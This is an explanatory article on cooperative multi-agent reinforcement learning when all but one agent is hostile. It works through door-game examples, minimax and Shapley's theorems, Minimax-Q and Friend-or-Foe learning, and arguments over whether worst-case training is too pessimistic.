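# When all but one agent in a team is hostile: whether the task stays solvable and what one cooperating agent can guarantee

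## A team in which every agent but one is hostile

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, programs, simulated players) that act in one environment, where the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. In a cooperative system, all the agents work towards a common goal. In the all-but-one case, or N−1 case, N−1 of the N agents work against that goal and one still pursues it. Researchers study this case mainly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and they disagree about whether the task is still solvable for the remaining agent.

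An agent may stop cooperating with its team because of hardware failures, software flaws or malicious attacks (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020, *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*). After a software update, it may also behave quite differently from the agent its teammates trained with (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*). Standard training does little to prepare agents for these changes, because each agent trains with well-behaved partners and comes to depend on their habits. More recently, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies tuned for cooperation often fail under real-world uncertainty.

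Most faults are milder than hostility, because a broken robot stops or wanders about rather than choosing the most damaging action. Hostility is still useful to model, because anything the lone cooperating agent can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour, it can also guarantee against milder faults.

### The setting as a game

The usual model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At every moment the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the robots on a factory floor. All N agents choose an action at the same time. The state and the joint action (the list of everyone's choices) determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Then the agents choose again.

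An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: given what the agent observes, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. Agents aim for a high return, which is the sum of their rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A value function, or Q-function, estimates an agent's expected return from a given state once every agent has chosen an action.

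In a cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward r, so no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. Phan and his co-authors model hostility by splitting the team into protagonists, which still receive r and try to maximise it, and antagonists, which receive −r and so try to minimise r. The states and available actions stay the same, so an antagonist can only take actions it could have taken as a loyal teammate. It may know more, though, because in the 2020 training method the antagonists can tell which agents are on which side, while the protagonists cannot explicitly do so.

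The antagonist ratio is the number of antagonists divided by N. It ranges from 0 up to, but not including, 1, because at 1 the team would have no protagonist. When all but one agent is hostile, the ratio has its highest possible value, (N−1)/N, which is two thirds in a team of three and seven eighths in a team of eight. This case is simpler than those with lower ratios in one respect, because a protagonist that knows it is the only one doesn't have to work out which teammates are hostile. If half of an eight-agent team is hostile, a given protagonist faces one of 35 possible sets of four antagonists and may not know which. If seven are hostile, the only possible set is all of its teammates.

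Reversing the antagonists' reward turns the team's task into a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The individual payoffs need not sum to zero, however. If one protagonist receives +1 and two antagonists receive −1 each, the sum is −1. Dividing the loss among the antagonists makes the sum zero without changing anyone's preferences. Game theorists call these games adversarial team games. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines them as games in which teammates receive identical payoffs and the two teams' totals are opposite.

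A team whose members have identical payoffs can be treated as a single player, as in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025), but only if the members can correlate their actions. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), enough communication within the team makes this possible, because the members can then coordinate all their actions. Antagonists that correlate their actions through a shared plan or random signal act as one player, and are more dangerous than the same antagonists acting separately.

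Most of this literature is about several cooperating agents facing one adversary. When all but one agent is hostile, one maximiser faces several minimisers instead. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that either problem can be restated as the other, so the mathematics carries over.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim that the all-but-one case is still solvable comes from the 2020 paper by Phan and colleagues at LMU Munich and Siemens. After proposing a way to train teams at any chosen antagonist ratio, they introduce a separate method for N−1 antagonists. They say in passing that this case can be considered the "most extreme but theoretically still solvable worst-case scenario in most MAS settings" (MAS means multi-agent systems). They don't prove this, define "solvable", or say which settings fall outside "most".

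In their 2021 paper, which shares five of its six authors with the one from a year earlier, Phan and colleagues discussed a training method in which each agent treats all the others as adversaries. They warned that it can lead to poor policies where a problem is "too difficult or even unsolvable for single productive agents". This is consistent with the earlier statement, since "most settings" leaves room for exceptions. But it would be hard to say how many exceptions there are, or whether a given task is one of them, without first defining "solvable".

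### Two doors

One of three agents, the leaver, has to get out of a room by door A or door B. Each of the other two can hold door A shut, hold door B shut or stand aside. All three choose at the same time. The team's reward is 1 if the leaver gets out and 0 otherwise, so a cooperative teammate stands aside.

In version 1, a door stays shut only if both other agents lean on it, while in version 2 one agent is enough. The leaver is a protagonist in both versions. The table gives the leaver's guaranteed chance of getting out, whatever the hostile agents do.

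| Hostile agents | Antagonist ratio | Version 1 (shutting a door takes two) | Version 2 (shutting a door takes one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 (the all-but-one case) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

A single antagonist in version 1 cannot hold a door shut, because the agent whose help it needs is standing aside. Two antagonists can together hold one door shut. If the leaver always chose A, they would hold A. If it chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1−p, they do best to hold the likelier door, which leaves the leaver a chance of success equal to the smaller of p and 1−p. This is largest when p is 1/2, so the leaver should toss a fair coin. That guarantees it a 1/2 chance even if the antagonists know about the coin, as long as they cannot see the result.

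A rule of this kind, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy. The guarantee it yields is the agent's security value, the most that an agent can assure itself whatever all the others do. For a single round, with a for the leaver's door and b for the joint choice of the other two, the formula is

security value = max over p of [ min over b of Σₐ p(a) · r(a, b) ].

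In the formula, the leaver fixes its probabilities first, and the antagonists then choose the most damaging reply. If the two antagonists in version 1 had no common plan and each tossed its own coin, they would lean on different doors half the time, and the leaver's chance would rise to 3/4. The table lists 1/2 because the leaver cannot count on that.

In version 2, a lone antagonist has the same power as the pair in version 1, so the guarantee falls to 1/2 one row earlier. Two antagonists can then block one door each, so the leaver cannot get out, however it randomizes its choice.

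### Three meanings of "solvable"

Calling the all-but-one case solvable may mean that the game has a value, a number v such that the protagonist has a policy that secures at least v and the antagonists have a joint policy that holds it to v. According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), Shapley proved that a value exists for every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. Correlated antagonists count as one player, so the result also covers the all-but-one case. Phan (2023) comes close to this sense in *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where he describes the equilibrium of a zero-sum game as a pair of policies, each of which maximises its own worst-case value. But the existence of a value does not guarantee the protagonist a good outcome. Both versions of the door game have a value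 with two hostile agents, but in version 2 that value is 0 and the leaver stays in the room.

"Solvable" may also mean that someone can compute the value, and a policy that secures it, with a reasonable amount of work. The doors example can be solved by hand, because the leaver has two choices and its two opponents have nine joint choices between them. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. In the simulated factory that Phan and his co-authors used in 2020, each agent has six actions, so seven antagonists in a team of eight have 6⁷, or 279,936, joint actions at every step. How easy the value is to compute also doesn't determine how good it is for the cooperating agent. In version 2, for example, the value is trivial to find but no use to the leaver.

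For anyone who runs such a team, the most important meaning of "solvable" is that the value is high enough for the task to succeed. This requires a threshold, which the game does not define. Version 2 fails at any threshold above zero. In version 1, whether a one-half chance of leaving is enough depends on what the door is for, and it would be poor odds for a fire exit. But if the leaver can try again and tosses a fresh coin each time, its chance of still being inside after five attempts is at most 1 in 32. Let v be the value of this repeated game, with a reward of 1 for leaving and a discount factor of γ. Each attempt either succeeds or puts the leaver back where it was, one step later, so v = ½ + ½γv, which gives v = 1/(2−γ). With the discount factor of 0.95 that Phan and his co-authors used, v is about 0.95. In version 2, the repeated game is still worth 0, however long it lasts.

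Tasks like version 2 occur in practice. The 2021 paper has a predator-prey simulation in which a predator captures its prey only if a second predator is within sight, so a lone protagonist can catch nothing while its hostile teammates stay out of view. When Phan and colleagues write of problems that are unsolvable for a single productive agent, they clearly mean that the agent cannot succeed. The meaning of the 2020 remark is less clear. The word "theoretically" suggests a claim that a value exists, but the restriction to "most" settings suggests a claim about success, since a claim about existence would hardly need it.

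Three views of the all-but-one case follow from these readings. The first accepts the 2020 remark and treats the case as the hardest that can still be solved, and so as the natural worst case to plan for. The second holds that the case is often unsolvable, or too severe to be worth preparing for. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, argue that treating all other agents as potential adversaries can produce overly conservative strategies, because adversaries are unlikely to take control of every agent. The third holds that the number of hostile agents matters little and that solvability depends on what the lone agent can check and do. The doors example gives this view some initial support, since the leaver faces the same two antagonists in both versions but has an even chance in one and none in the other.

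## The case for treating it as the hardest solvable case

Phan and colleagues did not prove that the all-but-one case is solvable, but much of a proof follows from game theory. If the N−1 antagonists are treated as a single opponent, theorems from 1928 and 1953 show that the game has a value. Short inequalities then show that whatever the lone agent can guarantee in this case, it can also guarantee in every milder one.

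### One opponent instead of N−1

Let agent 1 be the protagonist and b the joint action of all the others. Correlated antagonists act as one player, so we can treat b as the choice of a single opponent. The game then has two players, and the opponent has finitely many actions if each agent does.

For a single round of such a game, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928:

max over p of [ min over b of Σₐ p(a) · r(a, b) ] = min over q of [ max over a of Σ_b q(b) · r(a, b) ].

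The left side is the security value, where the protagonist commits to a mixed strategy p and the opponent replies. On the right, the opponent commits first, to probabilities q over the joint actions, and the protagonist replies. Moving second can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the right. Von Neumann showed that the two are equal if both sides may randomise. Without randomisation they can differ widely. In version 1 of the door game, where shutting a door takes two agents, a leaver that commits to one door gets 0, but if the antagonists commit first to one joint action, the leaver gets out for certain.

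Finding the best p is a problem in linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, uses rock, paper, scissors to explain the method, which finds the largest V such that some mixed strategy scores at least V against every action of the opponent. If the leaver in version 1 chooses door A with probability p, the conditions are V ≤ 1−p and V ≤ p. The largest possible V is again 1/2, which the leaver achieves by tossing a fair coin. The antagonists solve the mirror-image problem by tossing one coin between them and both leaning on the door it picks, so each door opens half the time.

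The antagonists have to share that coin, because against two separate coins the leaver's chance is 3/4, and other independent probabilities serve the antagonists no better. If they lean on door A with probabilities x and y, the leaver's chance is 1−xy at door A and 1−(1−x)(1−y) at door B. Since xy and (1−x)(1−y) cannot both exceed 1/4, the leaver always has at least a 3/4 chance at one of the doors. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) derives the same figure for three-player games with this structure. It is the threat value, the lowest payoff that antagonists can force when they randomise independently. The leaver's security value is still 1/2, because two antagonists can lean on the same door without a shared coin. Treating the antagonists as one player therefore doesn't lower the protagonist's guarantee.

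### From one round to many

In a stochastic game, the players' choices also affect the state from which play continues. Shapley's proof of 1953 deals with this by folding the future into the payoffs of a one-round game. Start with any guess V(s) at the value of each state. For state s, construct a one-round game in which actions a and b pay

r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′),

where P is the probability of moving to state s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. By the minimax theorem this game has a value. Doing the same for every state turns the list of guesses V into a new list, TV. If T leaves a list unchanged, each state's value already agrees with the values of the states that may follow it.

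There is exactly one such list. If every payoff in a one-round game changes by at most δ, the game's value also changes by at most δ, because the strategy that secured the old value still secures that value less δ, and the same holds in the other direction. If two lists of guesses differ by at most d in any state, the one-round payoffs built from them differ by at most γd, since the immediate rewards are identical and the future terms are averages multiplied by γ. The lists therefore differ by at most γd after one application of T. This makes T a contraction, and applying it repeatedly brings every starting guess to the same fixed point, V*.

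For the repeated door game in version 1, with γ = 0.95, T replaces V by ½ + ½ · 0.95 · V. Starting from 0, the next four guesses are 0.5, 0.738, 0.850 and 0.904, approaching the value of about 0.95 found earlier.

The protagonist can secure V*(s) by playing, in each state, the maximin strategy of that state's one-round game. Whatever the antagonists do, its expected reward now plus γ times V* at the next state is at least V*(s). The same inequality holds at every later state, so after n rounds the expected discounted rewards plus γⁿ times V* at the state reached add up to at least V*(s). The last term vanishes as n grows. With the roles reversed, the same argument gives the antagonists a joint policy that holds the protagonist to at most V*(s), and neither side needs to remember earlier rounds.

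Shapley's version used a chance of stopping in every round instead of a discount factor. The two versions are equivalent because the discount factor γ can stand for the probability that the game continues. If the chance of stopping is at least 1 in 20 and no single payoff exceeds M, the expected total is at most 20M, by a bound in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, later proved that finite games with no discounting also have a value, so the existence of a value doesn't depend on players caring less about the future.

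These proofs assume that both players observe the current state, but in the simulated factory of Phan and colleagues, each agent knows only its own tasks. An episode there lasts at most 50 steps, so the game is finite, and von Neumann's theorem applies if each "action" is a complete plan for every sequence of observations. The factory game therefore also has a value, though its payoff matrix is too large to write out.

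### Three bounds

For a game of any length, the protagonist's security value from a given starting state is

v = max over its policies of [ min over the others' joint policies of its expected return ].

A policy that attains this maximum is a maximin policy. It earns at least v whatever the others do, because the minimum covers every joint policy of the other agents, including those in which some are loyal, some are broken and some stand idle. A guarantee against N−1 antagonists therefore also holds against fewer. In version 1 of the door game, the fair coin secures 1/2 against two antagonists and does better against one or none.

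This may be worth little in Version 2, where one agent can shut a door. There v = 0, so every policy is a maximin policy, including always choosing door A. Against a single antagonist, always choosing A guarantees nothing, while a coin toss guarantees 1/2. A policy chosen for the all-but-one case therefore still guarantees v in the milder cases, but it may not be the best policy for them.

By definition, v is the most that any policy of the protagonist can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the antagonists also have a single joint policy that holds every policy of the protagonist to at most v, so they don't need to know which one it is using. In version 1 this joint policy is the shared coin, and in version 2 it is one antagonist at each door.

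The remaining bound concerns the whole team. Let G(H) be the most that the loyal agents can together guarantee when the set H is hostile, and suppose that one more agent, j, turns. The policies that guarantee the new, possibly lower, amount have to work whatever j does. If j had stayed loyal, its teammates could have used those same policies, ignored j and earned at least as much. So the guarantee never rises as more members turn hostile. Adding antagonists until only agent i is loyal gives

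G(nobody hostile) ≥ … ≥ G(H) ≥ … ≥ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is agent i's security value. The leaver's guarantees in the door game follow this pattern in both versions.

The protagonists can reach this lower limit without coordinating or knowing who is hostile. They all receive the same reward, so if each plays its own maximin policy, the team's expected return is at least the largest of their security values. This is probably the best argument for preparing for the all-but-one case, because an agent that can manage alone doesn't need to know which teammates it can trust.

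The inequality compares a hostile set only with larger sets that contain it, and the number of hostile agents does not by itself determine the guarantee. Suppose the leaver in version 1 may also stay where it is. If the leaver and one teammate are hostile, the third agent can keep both doors open by standing aside, but it cannot make the leaver walk out, so its security value is 0. If the two teammates are hostile and the leaver is loyal, the guarantee is 1/2, although two of the three agents are hostile in both situations. The all-but-one case is therefore N cases, one for each agent that might remain cooperative, so Phan and colleagues have to train N protagonists.

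If all N agents are hostile, no one is left to maximise r. The formula for v loses its outer maximum, leaving a cooperative task in which the team minimises the return. N−1 is therefore the largest number of hostile agents that still leaves someone to attempt the original task, and in this respect it is right to call the case the "most extreme". The case is also solvable in every finite game, if "solvable" means that a value exists.

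### Learning the maximin policy

Shapley's procedure requires the rewards and the transition probabilities, and an agent that learns by trial and error starts with neither. Ordinary Q-learning gets round this by nudging an estimate, after each step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It treats everyone else as part of the scenery. In 1994, Littman replaced "best" with "best in the worst case" and called the result Minimax-Q. After the agent plays a, the opponent plays b, and the game moves from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

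Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, b) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) ],

V(s′) = max over p of [ min over b′ of Σ p(a′) · Q(s′, a′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's next actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets. A linear program supplies both V(s′) and the mixed strategy p that the agent will use there.

In the repeated door game, Littman's algorithm learns to randomise after the leaver fails once at each door. Every estimate starts at 1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, suppose the leaver tries door A while both antagonists hold it. The estimate for that combination falls to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.975. The estimates for door B are still 1, so the state's value V stays at 1 and the leaver switches to B. After it fails there too, with both antagonists holding B, V drops to 0.9875 and the linear program gives each door a probability of 0.5.

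Littman had no proof of convergence at the time, but in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he recalls that he later found the conditions for one with Csaba Szepesvári. Their paper *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996) showed that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The proof uses the property behind Shapley's argument, that changing the payoffs by at most δ changes the value by at most δ. It requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and rewards of finite variance. Each combination of actions must occur infinitely often in every state. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

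An actual enemy has no reason to meet the condition on exploration. As Littman notes in the retrospective, an uncooperative opponent may let the learner see only a small part of the state space, and the learner may then play very badly elsewhere. He prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds a model of the game and treats states it has rarely visited as if they gave the maximum reward. R-Max behaves near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. The problem is less serious when designers train a team in simulation, because they control the antagonists and can make them explore.

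Littman tested Minimax-Q on two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid, where a good enough defender can block any predictable attack indefinitely. He trained each policy for a million steps, froze it, and then trained a new challenger to beat it. The two Minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their completed games against their challengers, while the two ordinary Q-learning policies won none. A true maximin policy would have won half, so Minimax-Q fell short of the security value even in this small game, but it came much closer than Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices.

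Freezing the policy simplified the experiment and also protected the agent from manipulation. Littman pointed out in 1994 that an opponent can lead an agent that keeps adapting into learning a poor policy and then exploit it. A hostile teammate could do the same by behaving well until the stakes are high. A fixed maximin policy is immune to this because its guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about the other agents.

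Minimax-Q has one opponent. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended the rule to any number of other agents, each of which the learner has to label in advance as a friend or a foe. The update has the same form as before, but friends join in the maximum and foes in the minimum, as in the formula in *Survey on Multi-Agent Q-Learning frameworks for resource management in wireless sensor network* (2021). For agent i the value becomes

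Vᵢ(s) = max over p of [ min over f of Σ p(c) · Qᵢ(s, c, f) ],

where c is a joint action of the agent and its friends, f is a joint action of its foes, and the sum runs over c. If every other agent is a friend, the rule looks for the best joint action of the whole team. If every other agent is a foe, it is Minimax-Q against a single opponent whose actions are the joint actions of all N−1 agents, which is exactly the all-but-one case. The table of estimates grows quickly with the number of foes, and neural-network methods such as M3DDPG and QMixMax, the method that Phan and colleagues built for N−1 antagonists, only approximate the minimum.

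Friend-or-Foe Q-learning has stronger convergence properties than Nash Q-learning, according to *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023). Nash Q-learning, by Hu and Wellman, computes an equilibrium among all the agents at each update. A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, but it has only one max-min value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (Bab and Brafman, 2008) cautions, however, that convergence theorems don't show how well an algorithm performs in practice.

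The labels also have to be right. In version 2 of the door game with one antagonist, a leaver that labels both teammates as friends expects to get out by either door. It may always choose A, and the antagonist then keeps it in. If the leaver labels the antagonist correctly, it tosses a coin, which guarantees it 1/2. If it labels both teammates as foes, it expects 0 from every policy and has no reason to prefer the coin. That estimate is too low, but treating everyone as a foe can never lead an agent to overestimate what it can guarantee.

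### What the bounds leave open

None of these inequalities gives the gap between v and the reward of a fully cooperative team. In the door game, the gap is half of the full reward in one version and all of it in the other. The factory's scoring rules imply a large gap. Each agent earns 1 point for each of its four tasks and another for reaching the exit, so a cooperative team of eight can collect up to 40 points before discounting and delay penalties. If seven antagonists do nothing, the total is at most 5, however well the eighth agent plays. Phan and colleagues avoid this comparison by measuring the share of protagonists that finish their own tasks. A lone agent can still score 100% on that measure, but "solved" then means only that it has finished its own tasks, and seven eighths of the factory's tasks may remain undone.

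The bounds also don't settle how the agent should act when the others are friendly. Suppose version 1 also has a gate that opens only if both teammates lift it, and leaving by the gate earns 10 points instead of 1. Hostile teammates will never lift it, so the maximin policy ignores the gate and picks a door by coin toss. With loyal teammates, this earns 1 point when 10 were available. If the teammates are either both loyal, and will lift the gate, or both hostile, the gate is the better choice on average whenever the chance that they are loyal exceeds 1 in 19, but an agent that maximises its worst case ignores it even when that chance is 99%.

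Littman acknowledged that the minimax criterion favours strategies that can force a draw against anyone over "more daring ones" that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others. His soccer results show a mild drawback of this caution. Against an opponent that moved at random, a Minimax-Q policy and an ordinary Q-learning policy, both trained against that same opponent, each won over 99% of their games. But the Minimax-Q policy completed only 6,500 games in 100,000 steps, while the other completed 11,300. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) treat limiting losses as only one of several competing objectives that a learning agent has to balance. They found that most leading algorithms do poorly in some important repeated games because they cannot make profitable compromises.

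## The case that it is too severe to be useful

Critics of the all-but-one case accept the inequalities but argue that the guarantee v is often worthless, and that an agent gives up too much to secure it when it isn't. They also doubt that agents learn much from partners that only sabotage them, or that so many teammates would ever turn hostile at once.

### Empty guarantees

In version 2 of the door game, where one agent can hold a door shut, two antagonists can keep the leaver's reward at 0, the lowest in the game. Every leaver policy has that same worst case, so the maximin rule cannot separate good policies from bad ones.

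In a single-round game, the protagonist can guarantee no more than the minimum reward exactly when the other agents have a joint action that yields that minimum whatever the protagonist does. Otherwise, for each of their joint actions, the protagonist has at least one action that earns more than the minimum. If it chooses at random among all its actions, it will sometimes pick that one, so its expected reward stays above the minimum. A task that gives no reward without a second willing agent, such as lifting a piano, always has a joint action that forces the minimum, because the others can all refuse to help without a shared plan.

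A small penalty for trying makes the problem worse. Suppose that in version 2 the leaver loses 0.01 for each attempt at a door. Staying put guarantees 0 and trying guarantees −0.01, so a maximin leaver never tries, even when both teammates are standing aside. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which one policy earns 0 in both of two situations and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The maximin rule selects the policy that always earns 0, and so never succeeds, because the other policy's worst result is −1.

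Dennis and colleagues studied training environments rather than teammates. If a program that designs mazes is rewarded when the learner fails, its best move is to wall off the goal. The learner then gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn. Phan and colleagues warned in 2021 about the same problem when each agent is trained against all the others, and their own experiments with N−1 antagonists also went badly.

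As a remedy, Dennis and colleagues propose rewarding the designer for the learner's regret, which is the best reward attainable in a situation minus the reward the learner earns. An impossible maze produces no regret, because no policy could have done better. In the door game with the 0.01 charge, suppose the teammates are either both loyal or both hostile. The leaver's largest possible regret is 0.01 if it tries a door, which happens when they are hostile, and 0.99 if it stays put, which happens when they are loyal, so minimising that regret means trying a door.

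Dennis and colleagues prove that this rule selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either. The first condition is hard to meet. In version 2 with one antagonist, one door is always open, but the leaver doesn't know which, so no policy always gets it out.

### What caution costs

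Even when the guarantee is more than trivial, critics object that securing it can give up too much expected reward. Suppose that acting alone always yields 2 points, while acting jointly yields 10 if the others help and 0 if they are hostile. The maximin choice is to act alone. If h is the probability that the others are hostile, joint action has an expected reward of 10(1 − h), which is more than 2 whenever h is below 0.8. An agent that is 90% sure its teammates will help expects 9 points from joint action. By acting alone, it gives up 7 points on average to avoid a 10% chance of ending up 2 points worse off.

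Minimising the maximum regret gives a compromise that doesn't require an estimate of h. If the agent acts jointly with probability q, its expected regret is 8(1 − q) with helpful teammates and 2q with hostile ones. Both equal 1.6 at q = 0.8. The agent then earns 8.4 on average if the others help and 0.4 if they don't, while the maximin policy earns 2 in both cases.

The example favors joint action because a failed attempt yields 0. If failure yields −L instead, the threshold for h falls from 0.8 to 8/(10 + L), which is 0.4 when L = 10 and about 0.07 when L = 100. Caution is therefore much easier to defend where a hostile teammate can do lasting damage than where it can only waste time.

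Cooperative learners can be too cautious even when none of them is hostile. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game in which two agents share every payoff. Depending on the partner's choice, the payoff from the action needed for the best joint result varies by 30 units, while the payoff from a safer action varies by only 4. An agent that averages over an unpredictable partner's choices lowers its estimate of the best action far more than its estimate of the safer one, and both agents can end up with a poor result that neither can improve alone. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation.

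The usual remedies make agents more optimistic, for example by raising their estimates faster than they lower them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put this on a mathematical footing. In one version of their method, an agent values an uncertain outcome x at

(1/β) · log E[exp(βx)],

where E is the average and β is a positive number. For small β the result is close to the ordinary average, and for large β it approaches the best possible outcome. A negative β would make the agent cautious and, in the limit, give the worst case. The maximin rule is therefore at one end of a scale, and the methods that helped in their cooperative tests are on the other side of the average.

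Optimism can also lead an agent to choose badly. If the others are hostile with probability 0.9, joint action in the example is worth 1 on average, less than the 2 from acting alone. But its value under the formula with β = 1 is about 7.7, so an optimistic agent would keep trying to work with teammates that are nearly always hostile. Zhang and colleagues assume that all agents share the same reward, which rules out hostile teammates.

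A milder approach keeps the adversary but limits how often it acts. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, argue that adversaries in exact opposition to an agent often induce "overly pessimistic behaviour". In their method, a separate learner called the Switcher decides at each step whether to make an agent malfunction, and which one. The Switcher receives a penalty c for each malfunction, so it intervenes only where the damage outweighs the penalty. In a simulated road network, it intervened mostly at intersections and at entry and exit points. As c approaches 0, the Switcher can intervene everywhere, and the agents become overly cautious again. Mguni and colleagues report gains in final performance of up to 44.6% in a foraging task and 116.7% in a combat game. These results support training against milder faults,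 but the Switcher disables only one agent at a time, so they don't show how an agent would perform as the only one cooperating.

### Self-sabotage

Adversarial training works well in zero-sum games, where an opponent that looks for weaknesses forces the learner to repair them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why it fails in cooperative games. An adversary trained to lower the team's reward can refuse to help or wreck the task without finding any weakness in its partner. They call this self-sabotage because the adversary shares the team's reward in the original game, so lowering it goes against the adversary's own incentive there.

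In one example, the victim chooses A or B, and the adversary chooses C, D or E. A is a good response to C, and B is a good response to D, but E gives the victim −1 whatever it does. An adversary trained to lower the victim's reward always plays E, so the victim learns nothing.

Their solution, rationality-preserving policy optimisation, lets the adversary pursue any objective but restricts it to policies that would be optimal with some possible partner. Formally, agent i solves

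maximise Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ) over πᵢ, subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some π′.

Here Oᵢ is the training objective, such as a low reward for the victim, and π₁ to πₘ are the policies of all the agents. π′ is any policy the other agents could have, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to it, meaning the policies that earn agent i the most of its original reward when the others follow π′. This restriction excludes E, which is never the best response, but allows D, which is the best response to B. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. The victim ends up choosing A and B with equal probability, which earns it at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

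The constraint is hard to impose directly. Rational Policy Gradient, the algorithm that Lauffer and colleagues propose, gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator, and the two play in a separate copy of the game. There the adversary simply tries to maximise its own reward, so it learns to respond well to whatever the manipulator does. The manipulator has the hostile objective, and can pursue it only by changing what the adversary learns. At each update, the algorithm

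- simulates one or more learning steps of the adversary with its manipulator;
- lets the updated adversary play with the victim and measures the victim's reward;
- adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's learning will lower that reward further;
- has the adversary take a real learning step.

Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training. They tested the method in several two-player games. In one, the agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet with matching coins. The table gives the average rewards of four agents in a version of this game where neither player can see the other's position. "Self-play" means the agent trained with copies of itself.

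| How the agent trained | Reward at end of training | With a saboteur | With a rational partner aiming for low reward | With a rational partner aiming for high regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with rational partners | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with rational partners | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

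The saboteur collects no coins, which holds every agent's score to 0, so testing with it cannot distinguish a capable agent from one that has learned nothing. The high-regret partner is more informative because it exposes a weakness in the self-play agent that the two agents trained with rational partners largely avoid. The low-reward partner is also rational but barely exposes that weakness.

The method found a similar weakness in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a rational adversary, because the agent expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise and the adversary went counterclockwise. Designers can fix a flaw like this. Partners trained by older methods blocked the plate dispenser instead, and designers can learn nothing from that about how well the other cook adapts.

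Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, also regard training against a reward-minimising partner as misaligned with cooperation. Their adversary could choose only among partners produced by a frozen generative model trained on examples of cooperative play. Even so, when told to minimise reward, it found a partner that stood still in a corner. Training worked better when the adversary maximised regret. In a study with 40 people, the agent trained this way scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the harder of two Overcooked kitchens, but had no significant advantage in the other.

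These results are good evidence against using saboteurs to prepare agents for unfamiliar but well-meaning partners, but weaker evidence against using them to prepare agents for hostile ones. Lauffer and colleagues note that their constraint has no effect in zero-sum games, because the most damaging policy is also the adversary's best response. The antagonists in Phan and colleagues' work receive −r, so sabotage is rational for them. Restricting training to partners that still value the team's reward excludes the all-but-one case by assumption, and the column of zeros in the table shows a lone agent's results when that assumption fails. Rational Policy Gradient also hasn't been proven to converge to rational strategies, and it can make training several times slower.

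### The odds of seven failures in eight

The remaining objection is that the case hardly ever arises. Suppose that each of eight agents fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability that exactly seven fail is

8 · 0.1⁷ · 0.9 = 0.00000072,

or about 7 in 10 million. The probability that at most two fail is 96%. Most failures are also milder than hostility, so seven hostile agents are less likely still. On these figures, a designer with a limited training budget should spend nearly all of it on one or two faulty teammates.

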